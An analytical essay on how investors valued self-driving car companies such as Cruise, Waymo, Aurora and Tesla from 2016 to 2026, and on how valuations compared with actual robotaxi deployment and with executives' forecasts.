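The $11.5 billion valuation of Cruise announced in General Motors' *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018) depended on the technology working. According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing for the stock market regulator, SoftBank would pay $900 million at once for 10.9% of Cruise, which implies a valuation of only $8.3 billion. It would pay the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment, and would then own 19.6%. Cruise still counted the promised money in its $19 billion valuation a year later. SoftBank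 had not paid it when GM bought out its stake in March 2022 and took over the commitment, according to General Motors' *GM Announces Additional Investment in Cruise* (2022).

SoftBank also had protection if Cruise did badly. Its shares earned a dividend of 7% a year, which Cruise could pay in further shares. If GM sold or closed Cruise, SoftBank would collect at least its original investment and any accumulated dividends before GM got anything. If Cruise did well, SoftBank could convert its holding into ordinary shares and share fully in the gain. After seven years, SoftBank could exchange its stake for GM shares or cash at a value set by independent appraisers.

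For example, suppose an investor thinks Cruise is equally likely to be worth $12 billion or to be sold for $2 billion. The company's expected value is then $7 billion, and an ordinary 10.9% stake is worth $763 million. With SoftBank's protection, the same stake is worth about $1.1 billion, because the investor would recover $900 million instead of $218 million if Cruise sold for $2 billion. The investor would therefore be willing to pay $900 million, and newspapers would report a valuation of $8.3 billion, even though the investor believed the company was worth $7 billion.

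Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the size of this effect. They used legal filings to value each class of share at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above their model's estimate of fair value, and at 14 companies it was more than double. At the average rate, a reported valuation of $30 billion would correspond to a fair value of about $20 billion, but this is only a rough guide to Cruise because share terms vary so much between companies.

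The sale of Zoox fits their argument. Amazon paid about 60% less than the 2018 valuation, yet most of Zoox's investors got their money back and some made a profit, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires autonomous vehicle startup Zoox in reported $1.2B deal* (2020). This was partly because Zoox had raised only about $1 billion in total, less than Amazon paid. But anyone who bought ordinary shares at the 2018 price would have lost more than half their money.

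Many investors also had something to gain besides a rise in the share price. Microsoft became the preferred supplier of cloud computing to both Cruise and GM. AutoNation, a chain of car dealers, put $50 million into Waymo and arranged for Waymo's vans to deliver its parts. Honda (2018) announced a $2.75 billion commitment to Cruise, but only $750 million bought shares. Honda would spend the rest over twelve years, largely on a vehicle the companies would develop together. An investor with a side deal like these can afford to overpay for shares, and the headline valuation is calculated by applying that price to all of the company's shares.

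Some deals involved much less cash than their stated value. Volkswagen's $2.6 billion investment in Argo AI consisted of $1 billion in funding and Volkswagen's own self-driving unit, which the parties valued at $1.6 billion, or nearly $8 million for each of its roughly 200 employees. Volkswagen also agreed to buy $500 million of Argo shares from Ford, so Argo's valuation of more than $7 billion was based partly on cash.

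Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in a deal that valued the unit at $4 billion and Aurora at $10 billion, according to domain-b's *Uber sells autonomous driving unit ATG to Aurora in $4bn all-stock deal* (2020). Aurora paid in its own shares, so the ratio between the two valuations mattered much more than their level. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that Uber and the unit's other investors and staff received 40% of Aurora. They would have received nearly the same share if the two sides had agreed on valuations of $2 billion and $5 billion. The only cash in the deal was $400 million that Uber paid to Aurora.

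Carey (2020) reported in *Uber ditches AV division in deal with Aurora Technologies* that the deal quadrupled Aurora's valuation from $2.5 billion to $10 billion. Much of that increase came from adding Uber's self-driving division. Aurora's earlier owners kept about 60% of the combined business, a stake worth $6 billion at the new valuation, or 2.4 times the old valuation.

All of these distortions are larger when investors buy small stakes. In May 2019, investors paid $1.15 billion for about 6% of Cruise, and AutoNation paid $50 million for less than 0.2% of Waymo. GM and Honda invested in Cruise's rounds as existing shareholders. GM, the majority owner, had good reason to prefer a high price because it gave up less of Cruise for each dollar outsiders invested.

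The prices are still some evidence. Fund managers such as T. Rowe Price and Fidelity risked their clients' money on the same companies, and they had no cloud contracts or car parts to sell. A change in one company's valuation can also be informative if the terms stay similar from round to round. But outsiders rarely see the terms, and a gap of 30% or 40% between two companies' headline figures may reflect only a difference in terms.

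### Listings through shell companies

A few self-driving companies went public more quickly by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a shell with no business of its own. A SPAC lists on the stock market, usually by selling shares at $10 each, and then looks for a private company to merge with, which takes over its listing. Luminar, a maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars, did this in December 2020, according to Market Realist's *Who Owns Aurora Innovation and Why Did It Partner with Uber?* In November 2021, Aurora did the same at a valuation of about $13 billion, and Embark, a driverless truck company, did so at about $5 billion.

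These valuations also came from negotiation, and the people negotiating had unusual incentives. The sponsors who set up a SPAC typically get about a fifth of its shares for almost nothing, but those shares are worthless unless a merger closes before a deadline. A sponsor can therefore profit from a deal that is bad for the other shareholders. Shareholders who dislike the merger can redeem their shares for $10 each, so those who keep their shares are the more optimistic ones.

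Once the merged company was trading, though, its price no longer depended only on optimists. Early backers could sell when their lock-ups ended, as with the internet companies of 1999, and investors who doubted the promised dates could bet against them directly by short-selling the shares.

### What was on the road

Valuations were rising before Waymo had launched a ride service. In August 2018, when Morgan Stanley raised its price target for Alphabet, Business Insider mentioned reports that human drivers regularly had to take over from the computer in Waymo's Phoenix tests and that people in the suburban test zone had made many complaints. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak expected Waymo to launch a ride service by the end of the year and thought the launch would make investors notice its value. Waymo launched one that December for the 400 people in its test programme, with a safety driver behind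 the wheel. The launch came on schedule, but the cars lacked the capability that justified the valuation. Nine months later, Nowak cited the safety drivers when he cut his estimate.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. According to The Robot Report, an Uber employee had complained in an email shortly before the crash that cars were being damaged almost every other day and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". Human drivers average about 35 times that distance between reported crashes, though the comparison is unfair to Uber because drivers don't report every scrape.

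The email shows that people inside the company knew how badly the cars drove, which the outside investors who set the valuations could not easily find out. The valuations show little sign of the "chilling effect" that Bloomberg said the death had on the industry. SoftBank agreed to its Cruise investment ten weeks after the death, and Morgan Stanley's $175 billion estimate came that summer. Thirteen months after the crash, Toyota (2019) announced that it, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank would put $1 billion into Uber's own self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The investors may have believed that Uber had fixed the problem. They may also have cared more about working with Uber, which Toyota already partly owned and which had agreed to use Toyota's vehicles.

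In October 2020, Waymo began offering the general public rides without a safety driver. The service started with existing customers and opened to everyone else over the following weeks. It covered about 50 square miles in the suburbs of Phoenix, where streets are wide and it rarely rains. This was a landmark demonstration of capability because passengers who had signed no confidentiality agreement could now pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel. But the deployment was tiny compared with the 26 million robotaxis UBS expected by 2030.

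The opening seems to have had little effect on Waymo's valuation, which was about $30 billion seven months before it and a little more than $30 billion eight months after. Investors may already have expected the opening in March 2020, in which case the earlier valuation would have included it. They may also have worried about Waymo's prospects, since the chief executive, the finance chief and other senior staff left in the spring of 2021 amid doubts that the technology could be extended to other places. The reported figures are also too vague to rule out a rise of several billion dollars.

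Cruise, with the same $30 billion valuation, did not begin testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat until December 2020. The Detroit Bureau reported that in June 2021 GM's finance arm offered Cruise a $5 billion credit line to buy driverless shuttles that GM would build. By then, Waymo had applied for a permit to run a commercial service in San Francisco, Cruise's home city.

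## Self-driving cars from 2022 to 2026: collapse, service and recovery

Most people who bought shares in newly listed self-driving companies in 2020 and 2021 had lost heavily by October 2022. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) cited figures from Crunchbase, a firm that tracks start-ups, showing that the market valuations of 14 such companies had fallen by 81% on average since they went public. Embark, a driverless truck company that had listed at about $5 billion eleven months earlier, was down 97%.

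Private valuations fell too, though by less. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake in Cruise at a price that implied Cruise was worth about $19 billion, down from $30 billion fourteen months earlier, according to TTNews' *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated*. By October, Intel had cut its target valuation for Mobileye's planned stock market listing from a reported $50 billion or more to about $16 billion. It had paid $15.3 billion for the company in 2017.

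### Why share prices fell so far

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to just over 3% by October. Higher rates reduce the value of any company whose profits lie far in the future, because investors can earn more on safe bonds. Investors also expected to wait longer for profits from self-driving cars. Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas, who in 2015 had put a high value on a Tesla ride service, now thought driverless cars could be 10 or 20 years away.

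The table applies the valuation formula to a company whose investors had expected a single payoff in ten years and discounted it at 10%.

| What changes | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|
| Discount rate rises to 13% | 24% |
| Wait lengthens to 20 years | 61% |
| Both | 77% |

Without any delay, the discount rate would have had to rise to 30% to cause an 81% fall, so interest rates alone are a poor explanation. A long delay combined with a moderate rise in the discount rate comes close to producing that fall. But a drop in the chance of success from 50% to 19% would have lowered valuations as much as the ten-year delay, and share prices would look the same in either case.

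Comparison with other shares gives a rough idea of how much of the fall was due to bad news about self-driving. The Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value between January and mid-October 2022, while Aurora, Embark and TuSimple, another driverless truck company, each lost at least 80%. Young technology companies usually swing more than the index. If these three swung twice as much, the general slump would account for a loss of about two thirds, and bad news about self-driving for the loss of about 40% of what was left. Mobileye had a driver-assistance business and so depended much less on driverless cars arriving soon, yet Intel cut its target valuation for the company by about two thirds, which also suggests that the general slump mattered a lot.

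Low share prices then made failure more likely, because these companies had to keep raising money to pay their engineers. A company raising $1 billion must give new investors a sixth of its shares if it is valued at $5 billion before the investment, and half if it is valued at $1 billion. In September 2022 Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sent staff a memo that raised the possibility of cutting costs, taking the company private or trying to sell it to Apple or Microsoft. Aurora survived, and by late 2024 it was preparing to haul freight on Texas freeways in driverless trucks.

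Some observers concluded that the technology itself had failed. Oreskovic described a Bloomberg Businessweek article which argued that self-driving cars would stay in testing until someone made a breakthrough in computing, because nobody could predict every odd situation on the road. Oreskovic disagreed, but thought it might be "quite awhile" before the industry recovered. That month, Waymo was preparing to offer rides in Los Angeles, and Cruise planned to extend its San Francisco robotaxi service to Phoenix and Austin.

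### Why Ford and GM stopped paying

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI later that October, a little over two years after a deal that valued it at $7.5 billion. Ford did not see a path to profit for a number of years, according to *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024). That was a judgement about money and time, and an owner who would have to fund a project until it became profitable can sensibly close it even if it may well work.

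Suppose an owner must spend $1 billion a year for ten years to have a 50% chance of ending up with a company worth $30 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, the spending costs $6.7 billion in today's money and the chance is worth $6.9 billion, so the owner should carry on. At 10%, the spending costs $6.1 billion and the chance is worth $5.8 billion, so the owner should stop, even though the technology's prospects are the same.

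GM kept funding Cruise for another two years. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. Regulators suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars in California and accused the company of concealing details of the crash. Cruise took its cars off the road, replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

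The accident badly damaged Cruise but didn't end it by itself. *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) reported that Cruise had resumed testing in Houston and other cities, and that GM had said it still planned to relaunch the service. GM withdrew on 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the crash. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, blamed the time and expense of building up a robotaxi business and "an increasingly competitive market". High interest rates don't explain the decision well, since the Federal Reserve had begun to cut rates that September. If competition from Waymo was part of the reason, Cruise closed partly because driverless cars were working.

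Krisher found that Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million. GM had once planned for it to bring in $1 billion in 2025 alone. GM's shares rose by about 3% after the announcement. GM was worth a little under $60 billion, so the gain was less than $2 billion, or about two years of the savings GM expected, at $1 billion a year. Investors must have expected GM to give up fairly soon anyway, or thought that Cruise was still worth something.

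### Waymo's service grew during the slump

Waymo extended its driverless service throughout these years. In 2020 it covered about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix. By October 2024 it was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2024). In November, a month before GM gave up on Cruise, it opened its service in 80 square miles of Los Angeles to anyone. The crash in listed shares therefore did not mean that the leading company's technology had stalled.

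Alphabet also had the money to be patient. In 2024, it promised Waymo up to $5 billion over several years. Even in the third quarter of 2026, the division that includes Waymo had a loss equal to only about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit.

Waymo's valuation shows no crash, but one could have gone unrecorded because the company raised no outside money between June 2021, when investors valued it at a little over $30 billion, and October 2024, when it raised $5.6 billion. *Alphabet's Waymo Eyes $100B Valuation In Fresh Funding Round* (Ashraf, 2025) gives its valuation in the later round as $45 billion. If that includes the new cash, as is usual, the existing business was worth about $39 billion, and the 2021 investors had gained roughly 8% a year. That was a modest return on such a risky company, whose service had spread from one suburban area to three large cities over the same period.

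### From $45 billion to $126 billion

Waymo's valuation then rose much faster. In February 2026 the company raised $16 billion at a post-money valuation of $126 billion. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) gives the size of its service at the time, and the vehicle count in the second row comes from Reuters' *Waymo in talks to raise billions at over $100 billion valuation* (2025).

| Date | Valuation | Rides a week | Vehicles | US metropolitan areas | Driverless miles so far |
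|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $45 billion | over 100,000 | no figure | 3 | over 25 million (August) |
| February 2026 | $126 billion | over 400,000 | over 2,500 (December 2025) | 6 | 127 million |
| Late 2026 | about $140 billion, in talks | over 500,000 | about 4,000 | 15 | over 270 million (June) |

Between the first two dates, the value of the existing business rose from $45 billion to $110 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, it would have risen to $51 billion simply because success was sixteen months closer. The rest of the increase must reflect better prospects. Investors might have brought forward the expected date of success by eight years, raised its probability from 40% to 86%, or decided that success would be worth more than twice as much. Rides had quadrupled, which could have justified some of each change.

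Waymo's revenue grew more slowly than its valuation. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Waymo's annualised revenue (the latest rate extended over a full year) at about $125 million at the end of 2024 and $284 million at the end of 2025. On those estimates, investors valued the company at about 360 times revenue in October 2024 and about 440 times in February 2026.

Waymo's ride growth slowed in 2026. Its yearly total more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million, but Sacra puts weekly rides at 450,000 in December 2025 and more than 500,000 in November 2026, while the fleet grew by about 60%. If these numbers are close to exact, average daily rides per car fell from about 26 to about 18. This is only weak evidence that demand is falling behind supply, because a new city probably starts with fewer rides per car and Waymo may have rounded its latest figure down a long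 way.

### A loan, a freeway ban and a share sale

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time. It had sought a little over $3 billion but raised $5 billion from a group led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street, according to Dina (2026), in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*. The interest rate was reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone costs about $262 million a year, nearly as much as Sacra's estimate of Waymo's annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

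A loan's terms reflect a different forecast from a share price. Shareholders can make many times their money if Waymo comes to dominate a huge market, whereas lenders get back only what they lent, with interest. Lenders therefore care mainly about whether the company can pay its debts over the next few years. If they expected to lose half their money in a default, a margin of 5.25 points would cover a default risk of about 10% a year. Their estimate of the risk was probably lower, because the margin also pays them for tying up their money. They may also have expected Alphabet to rescue Waymo in a crisis.

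Waymo plans to spend part of the loan on expanding its fleet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* also gave an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The fleet was still about 4,000 on 4 November, so it would have to double in eight weeks to meet the interim target.

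On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into an active construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities, as it had in May after similar incidents, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). It had gradually resumed them from late July, but the regulator found that its cars were still entering construction zones despite Waymo's fixes. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

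The overall safety record is good despite these failures. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need 161 million miles to prove a 20% advantage. Waymo has driven well over that distance and reports a much larger advantage, though it chose the comparison itself. Cars with a good average across all roads can also still perform badly in one rare situation, such as a closed freeway lane.

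Three weeks after the ban, news outlets reported that Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion. Blackstone and the venture capital firm Sequoia would jointly lead the sale, which would raise about $500 million, according to *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The talks were at an early stage, and the terms could still change.

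Even if the sale goes ahead, it will be weak evidence. Buyers would be paying for less than 0.4% of the company. Blackstone already lends to Waymo and Sequoia helped lead the February round, so both would gain from a higher valuation. Most of the increase would also require no change in investors' expectations, since at a discount rate of 10%, $126 billion in February would grow to about $136 billion by December. A price of $140 billion would mean that investors thought Waymo's prospects were about the same after ten months of expansion, a freeway ban and two recalls.

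### Waymo inside Alphabet

Waymo does not publish accounts. Hong reports that revenue in Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, rose only 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, to $372 million, while the division's operating loss rose 43%, to $2.05 billion. The division also sells internet services, so both figures cover more than Waymo. Sacra's estimates for 2025 imply revenue of about $12 a ride. At that rate, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $79 million a quarter, or about a fifth of the division's revenue. The $126 billion valuation would then equal about 400 years of Waymo's revenue, compared with 85 years of the whole division's.

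Alphabet's share price is little help in valuing Waymo. On 29 October 2026, Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value, almost four times Waymo's valuation, in its worst day since it went public in 2004. Analysts blamed Google's search business. If investors had also decided that day that Waymo was worth 10% more, the gain of about $13 billion would have been too small to notice in Alphabet's share price.

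### Tesla, the largest public bet

Tesla is the biggest company whose shares investors buy partly as a bet on driverless cars. At the end of 2024 the stock market valued it at about $1.3 trillion, more than 180 times its $7.1 billion profit for that year. At 25 times profit, a generous multiple for a carmaker, its existing business would have been worth about $180 billion. The other $1.1 trillion, or 86% of the total, would then have depended on future growth. Investors' hopes rested in large part on robotaxis, but also on humanoid robots, batteries and better car sales, and the share price does not show how much each contributed. Analysts who have tried to value them separately have revised their estimates substantially, as Jonas did when he cut his estimate for a Tesla ride service.

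Investors do react to news about the robotaxis. Tesla's shares fell by as much as 10% in October 2024 after it presented its planned vehicles at an event. That reduced its market value by about $75 billion, more than the valuation Waymo received that month. Donald Trump then won the presidential election with Musk's support, and many investors expected looser regulation and other benefits for Tesla. By the end of December, Tesla's shares were almost 70% above their price before the event and nearly double their low after it, although the cars had made no comparable advance and Tesla still had no driverless service.

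Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020 failed, but he kept giving dates for progress on self-driving. In July 2020 he expected Tesla to complete the basic functions of a car that could drive itself anywhere that year. In January 2022 he expected Tesla's system to become safer than a human driver within the year. His later forecasts were more specific.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2024: Model 3 and Model Y cars running without human drivers in 2025 | The public could ride without a safety monitor from January 2026 |
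| 2024: robotaxis with no steering wheel in 2026, starting in California and Texas | In service in Texas in 2026 |
| 2025: 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025 | Missed; about 20 cars without monitors in June 2026 |

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 20 cars, each with an employee on board to monitor it. China's National Business Daily reported that a year later the service covered the whole Austin area but had hardly any more cars (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*). Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, and Waymo had 577. Musk was waiting for a new version of the software before adding many more cars. Tesla's Austin fleet had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a monitor on board.

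Expansion then sped up. Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that it was unclear whether these included trips with monitors or tests before the service opened. The Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, was operating in Austin and Dallas and due in Miami on 10 December.

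Estimates of the fleet vary with what people count. Kothari cites a total of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on sightings by the public. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the same site had found only 34 driverless cars in Houston in late October, when Tesla extended its service area there to the city centre. A map of service areas can therefore be very misleading about deployment. A large area with few cars means long waits, and most people who open the app may not get a ride.

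In November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Its targets include a million robotaxis in operation, the number he had promised for 2020. Starting from 1,300 vehicles, Tesla would need between nine and ten years to reach a million if the fleet doubled every year, or just under five if it doubled every six months.

### Chinese operators

Waymo ran a little over 2,500 of the roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis in the world at the end of 2025. Tesla had very few, so most of the remaining 4,500 were probably in China or belonged to Chinese companies elsewhere. Shares in two of these companies, WeRide and Pony AI, are a purer bet on robotaxis than shares in Alphabet or Tesla. WeRide listed on the Nasdaq on 25 October 2024, the day Waymo announced its $5.6 billion funding round, and Pony AI had already filed for an American listing. Their share prices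 also depend on Chinese regulation and on relations between China and the United States, so it is hard to infer from them, too, what investors expect of the technology.

Pony's finance chief, Wang Haojun, told National Business Daily that robotaxis are a business of scale. With more cars in a city, passengers wait less and cancel less often, and cars spend less time driving empty. He also warned that cheap vehicles are not enough, because charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff are expensive too. If he is right, a company's profits could stay low for years after its technology works, then rise quickly in cities where it has enough cars.

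### Goldman Sachs's forecasts

In 2025, when just over 1,500 robotaxis were in commercial use in the United States, Goldman Sachs forecast that there would be about 35,000 in 2030, with revenue of $7 billion a year, or about 8% of the American ride-hailing market. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) raised the revenue forecast to $19 billion. That would be more than a fifth of the market if its size matches the earlier forecast. It would also require about 95,000 cars at the $200,000 of revenue per car that the earlier forecast implied.

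Goldman attributed the industry's faster growth to better safety records and stronger demand. It also changed its assumptions about costs. In 2025 it assumed that each remote operator, who helps cars when they get stuck, could look after three cars, and in 2026 it assumed six. But it lowered the bottom of its expected range for gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of rides) from 40% to 30%, and kept the top at 50%.

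The bank now expects about a million robotaxis worldwide in 2030, compared with the 26 million that UBS forecast in 2018. It expects global revenue of $415 billion by 2035, with only $48 billion from the United States.

These figures allow a rough check of Waymo's $126 billion valuation against its potential revenue. If Waymo takes 70% of the American market in 2035 with a gross margin of 40%, and keeps half of its gross profit after engineering and other overheads, it would earn $6.7 billion a year. At twenty times profit, it would be worth about $134 billion in 2035, or $57 billion in 2026 at a discount rate of 10%. At 5%, the 2026 value would still be only $87 billion. Neither 2026 value subtracts the losses Waymo will make before 2035.

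Investors who paid the February price were therefore counting on much more than the American market Goldman forecast. They may have expected large profits abroad or from trucks, or higher profit margins. They may also have thought the forecast was too low. Goldman had just multiplied its 2030 estimate by 2.7, and a similar revision to its 2035 forecast would raise it from $57 billion to about $154 billion.

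## How accurate the prices and the promised dates were

Investors in self-driving cars were right that driverless taxis would come. They and the industry's executives were mostly wrong about when, and investors were poor at picking the companies that would survive. The table lists the main valuations alongside the service available to the public without a safety driver at the time.

| Date | Valuation | Kind of figure | Driverless service open to the public |
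|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Cruise, about $1 billion | Purchase, as reported | None |
| March 2017 | Mobileye, $15.3 billion | Purchase | None |
| August 2018 | Waymo, $175 billion | Analyst's model | None |
| September 2019 | Waymo, $105 billion | Analyst's model | None |
| March 2020 | Waymo, $30 billion | Funding round, as reported | None |
| January 2021 | Cruise, $30 billion | Funding round | Waymo's, in about 50 square miles near Phoenix |
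| June 2021 | Waymo, more than $30 billion | Funding round | The same |
| October 2022 | 14 listed companies, down 81% on average | Share prices | Waymo in Phoenix, Cruise in San Francisco |
| October 2024 | Waymo, about $45 billion | Funding round | Waymo, 150,000 rides a week in 3 metropolitan areas |
| February 2026 | Waymo, $126 billion | Funding round | Waymo, 400,000 rides a week in 6 metropolitan areas |
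| December 2026 | Waymo, about $140 billion | Share sale, in talks | Waymo, over 500,000 rides a week in 15 cities |

People who doubted the cars would ever work looked most credible in late 2023, when California suspended Cruise's licence. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described these sceptics as "ultimately validated". Within ten months of the column, Waymo was giving 150,000 paid rides a week.

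The dates were much less accurate than the prices. Eight of the nine promises and forecasts listed earlier failed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty predictions that leading executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his strict count none of those had come true. Analysts' dates look no better. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2017 that there would be three million Waymo cars by 2030. To reach that number, the current fleet of 4,000 would have to grow more than fivefold every year for four years.

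Investors also misjudged the companies. In early 2021 they valued Cruise and Waymo at about the same amount, but four years later GM had stopped funding Cruise. Amazon had bought Zoox in 2020 for $1.3 billion, less than a twentieth of Cruise's valuation seven months later. Zoox now carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Brooks ranks it a distant second to Waymo. It is still unknown who will profit. Hong calculated that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

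### Whether prices led or followed

If prices forecast deployment, they should rise before the service grows. The 2018 estimates came before the service, but so many years early that Morgan Stanley had cut its figure long before the growth began. Later valuations mostly rose after the service had grown. Waymo's valuation barely moved when the company opened its service to the public in October 2020. By October 2024 the service had spread to three large metropolitan areas, but the valuation was only about 50% higher than in 2020.

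The jump to $126 billion also came late, at the end of a year of growth in rides. Sacra puts Waymo's weekly rides at about 200,000 in early 2025 and 450,000 that December, when, according to Fortune, Waymo was seeking a valuation of more than $100 billion. Investors who had bought in October 2024 saw their shares rise to about 2.4 times what they had paid in sixteen months. If they had expected rides to grow so fast, they would have been willing to pay much more. They may still have made a sensible bet that turned out well, since a fair price for an uncertain company has to leave room for good surprises.

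Part of the delay occurred because Waymo got no new valuation for more than three years after June 2021. Listed companies got a new price every day, but those prices fell while Waymo expanded.

Valuations followed rides much more closely than they followed revenue. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of $388 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week*. Two years later it had $372 million, although Waymo's valuation and rides had both roughly tripled. The division's other businesses must have shrunk, so its accounts are a poor guide to Waymo.

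### The price of a weekly ride

Dividing Waymo's valuation by its weekly rides gives a surprisingly steady number.

| Date | Valuation | Rides a week | Valuation per weekly ride | Valuation per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $45 billion | 150,000 | $300,000 | no figure |
| February 2026 | $126 billion | 400,000 | $315,000 | about $50 million |
| December 2026 | $140 billion, in talks | 500,000 | $280,000 | about $35 million |

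Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the figure of 150,000 rides a week four days after Waymo announced its October 2024 funding round. Newspapers were still using the August figure of 100,000, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Already Shot Up To 150,000 Passengers A Week!* (2024) pointed out that rides had grown by half in two months.

A price of $300,000 for each weekly ride implies enormous growth. If Waymo eventually makes $3 of profit per ride and investors value it at 20 times its yearly profit, each weekly ride would be worth 52 × $3 × 20, or $3,120. At that rate, Waymo would need about 14 million rides a week to be worth $45 billion and about 45 million to be worth $140 billion. Both figures would be larger if they accounted for how long investors must wait for those profits.

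The eventual size that investors were paying for therefore seems to have tripled along with the actual service. If investors had kept a fixed idea of the eventual market, the $45 billion valuation would have grown at a 10% discount rate to about $55 billion by December 2026, or a little over $70 billion with the $16 billion Waymo raised in February. The valuation per weekly ride would have fallen by half, to about $140,000. The steady ratio suggests that investors raised their expectations to match Waymo's growth, so the price mostly reflected growth that had already happened.

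Each new city was evidence that the service could spread, so investors could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of success. That could also explain the steady ratio, but only by coincidence and only for a while, because the chance cannot rise above 100%.

Three points are too few to choose between these explanations. Using the August figure of 100,000 rides would make the first ratio $450,000, and the pattern would disappear. Waymo describes its ride counts as "more than" a round number, so each ratio could be too high by a tenth or more. The valuation per vehicle fell by about 30% during 2026, and someone who tries enough ratios will find one that stays steady. The prices are also not independent. Alphabet led the October 2024 round, according to The Star's *Waymo seeks to raise US$16bil in financing round* (2026), and was expected to supply most of the cash in February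 2026. The third price comes from a deal that may not happen.

The ratio of valuation to weekly rides did not hold earlier. At $300,000 per weekly ride, the June 2021 valuation would have required 100,000 rides a week, which Waymo reached more than three years later.

### Buying every company at once

An investor who bought four leading developers outright at their valuations around 2021 would have depended less on picking the right one.

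| Company | Valuation around 2021 | Worth in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $30 billion | $140 billion, in talks |
| Cruise | $30 billion | nothing |
| Argo AI | $7.5 billion | nothing |
| Aurora | $13 billion | counted here as nothing |

The total cost is about $80 billion. To earn 10% a year from mid-2021 to December 2026, the basket would have to be worth about $136 billion. Waymo alone seems to be enough, even on the harsh assumption that Aurora's shares are worth nothing.

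But investors have put another $21.6 billion into Waymo since then, and subtracting it leaves about $118 billion, 13% short of the target. Even that figure overstates the earlier owners' share, because the new investors also own part of Waymo's gains. They received about 12% of the company in October 2024 and 13% in February 2026. Owners from 2021 who bought no more shares would have kept about 76% of Waymo, worth $107 billion, and their basket would have earned about 5% a year.

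That return is low for so much risk, but much higher than one would expect in an industry where two of four leading companies closed. Suppose investors know that one of four companies will be worth $140 billion in five and a half years and the others nothing, but cannot tell which. At a discount rate of 10%, the winner is worth about $83 billion today, so each company is worth a quarter of that, or about $21 billion. When three of the four fail, their shareholders lose everything and their valuations look absurd in hindsight, but an investor who owned all four equally still earns 10% a year.

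Real investors did not have such a simple choice, and the result depends almost entirely on Waymo's latest valuation. In October 2024, two months before GM stopped funding Cruise, the 2021 owners' stake in Waymo was worth about $39 billion, less than half of what the basket had cost. Anyone who did the calculation then would have called the 2021 valuations a bubble. Waymo would have to be worth about $178 billion now for the basket to have earned the full 10%.

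The choice of companies also improves the basket's result, because it leaves out Embark and the other small listed companies whose shares collapsed. Ordinary investors could buy those shares but not Waymo's. GM, Ford and Volkswagen also did worse than the imaginary owner, because they kept funding Cruise and Argo until they shut the two companies down.

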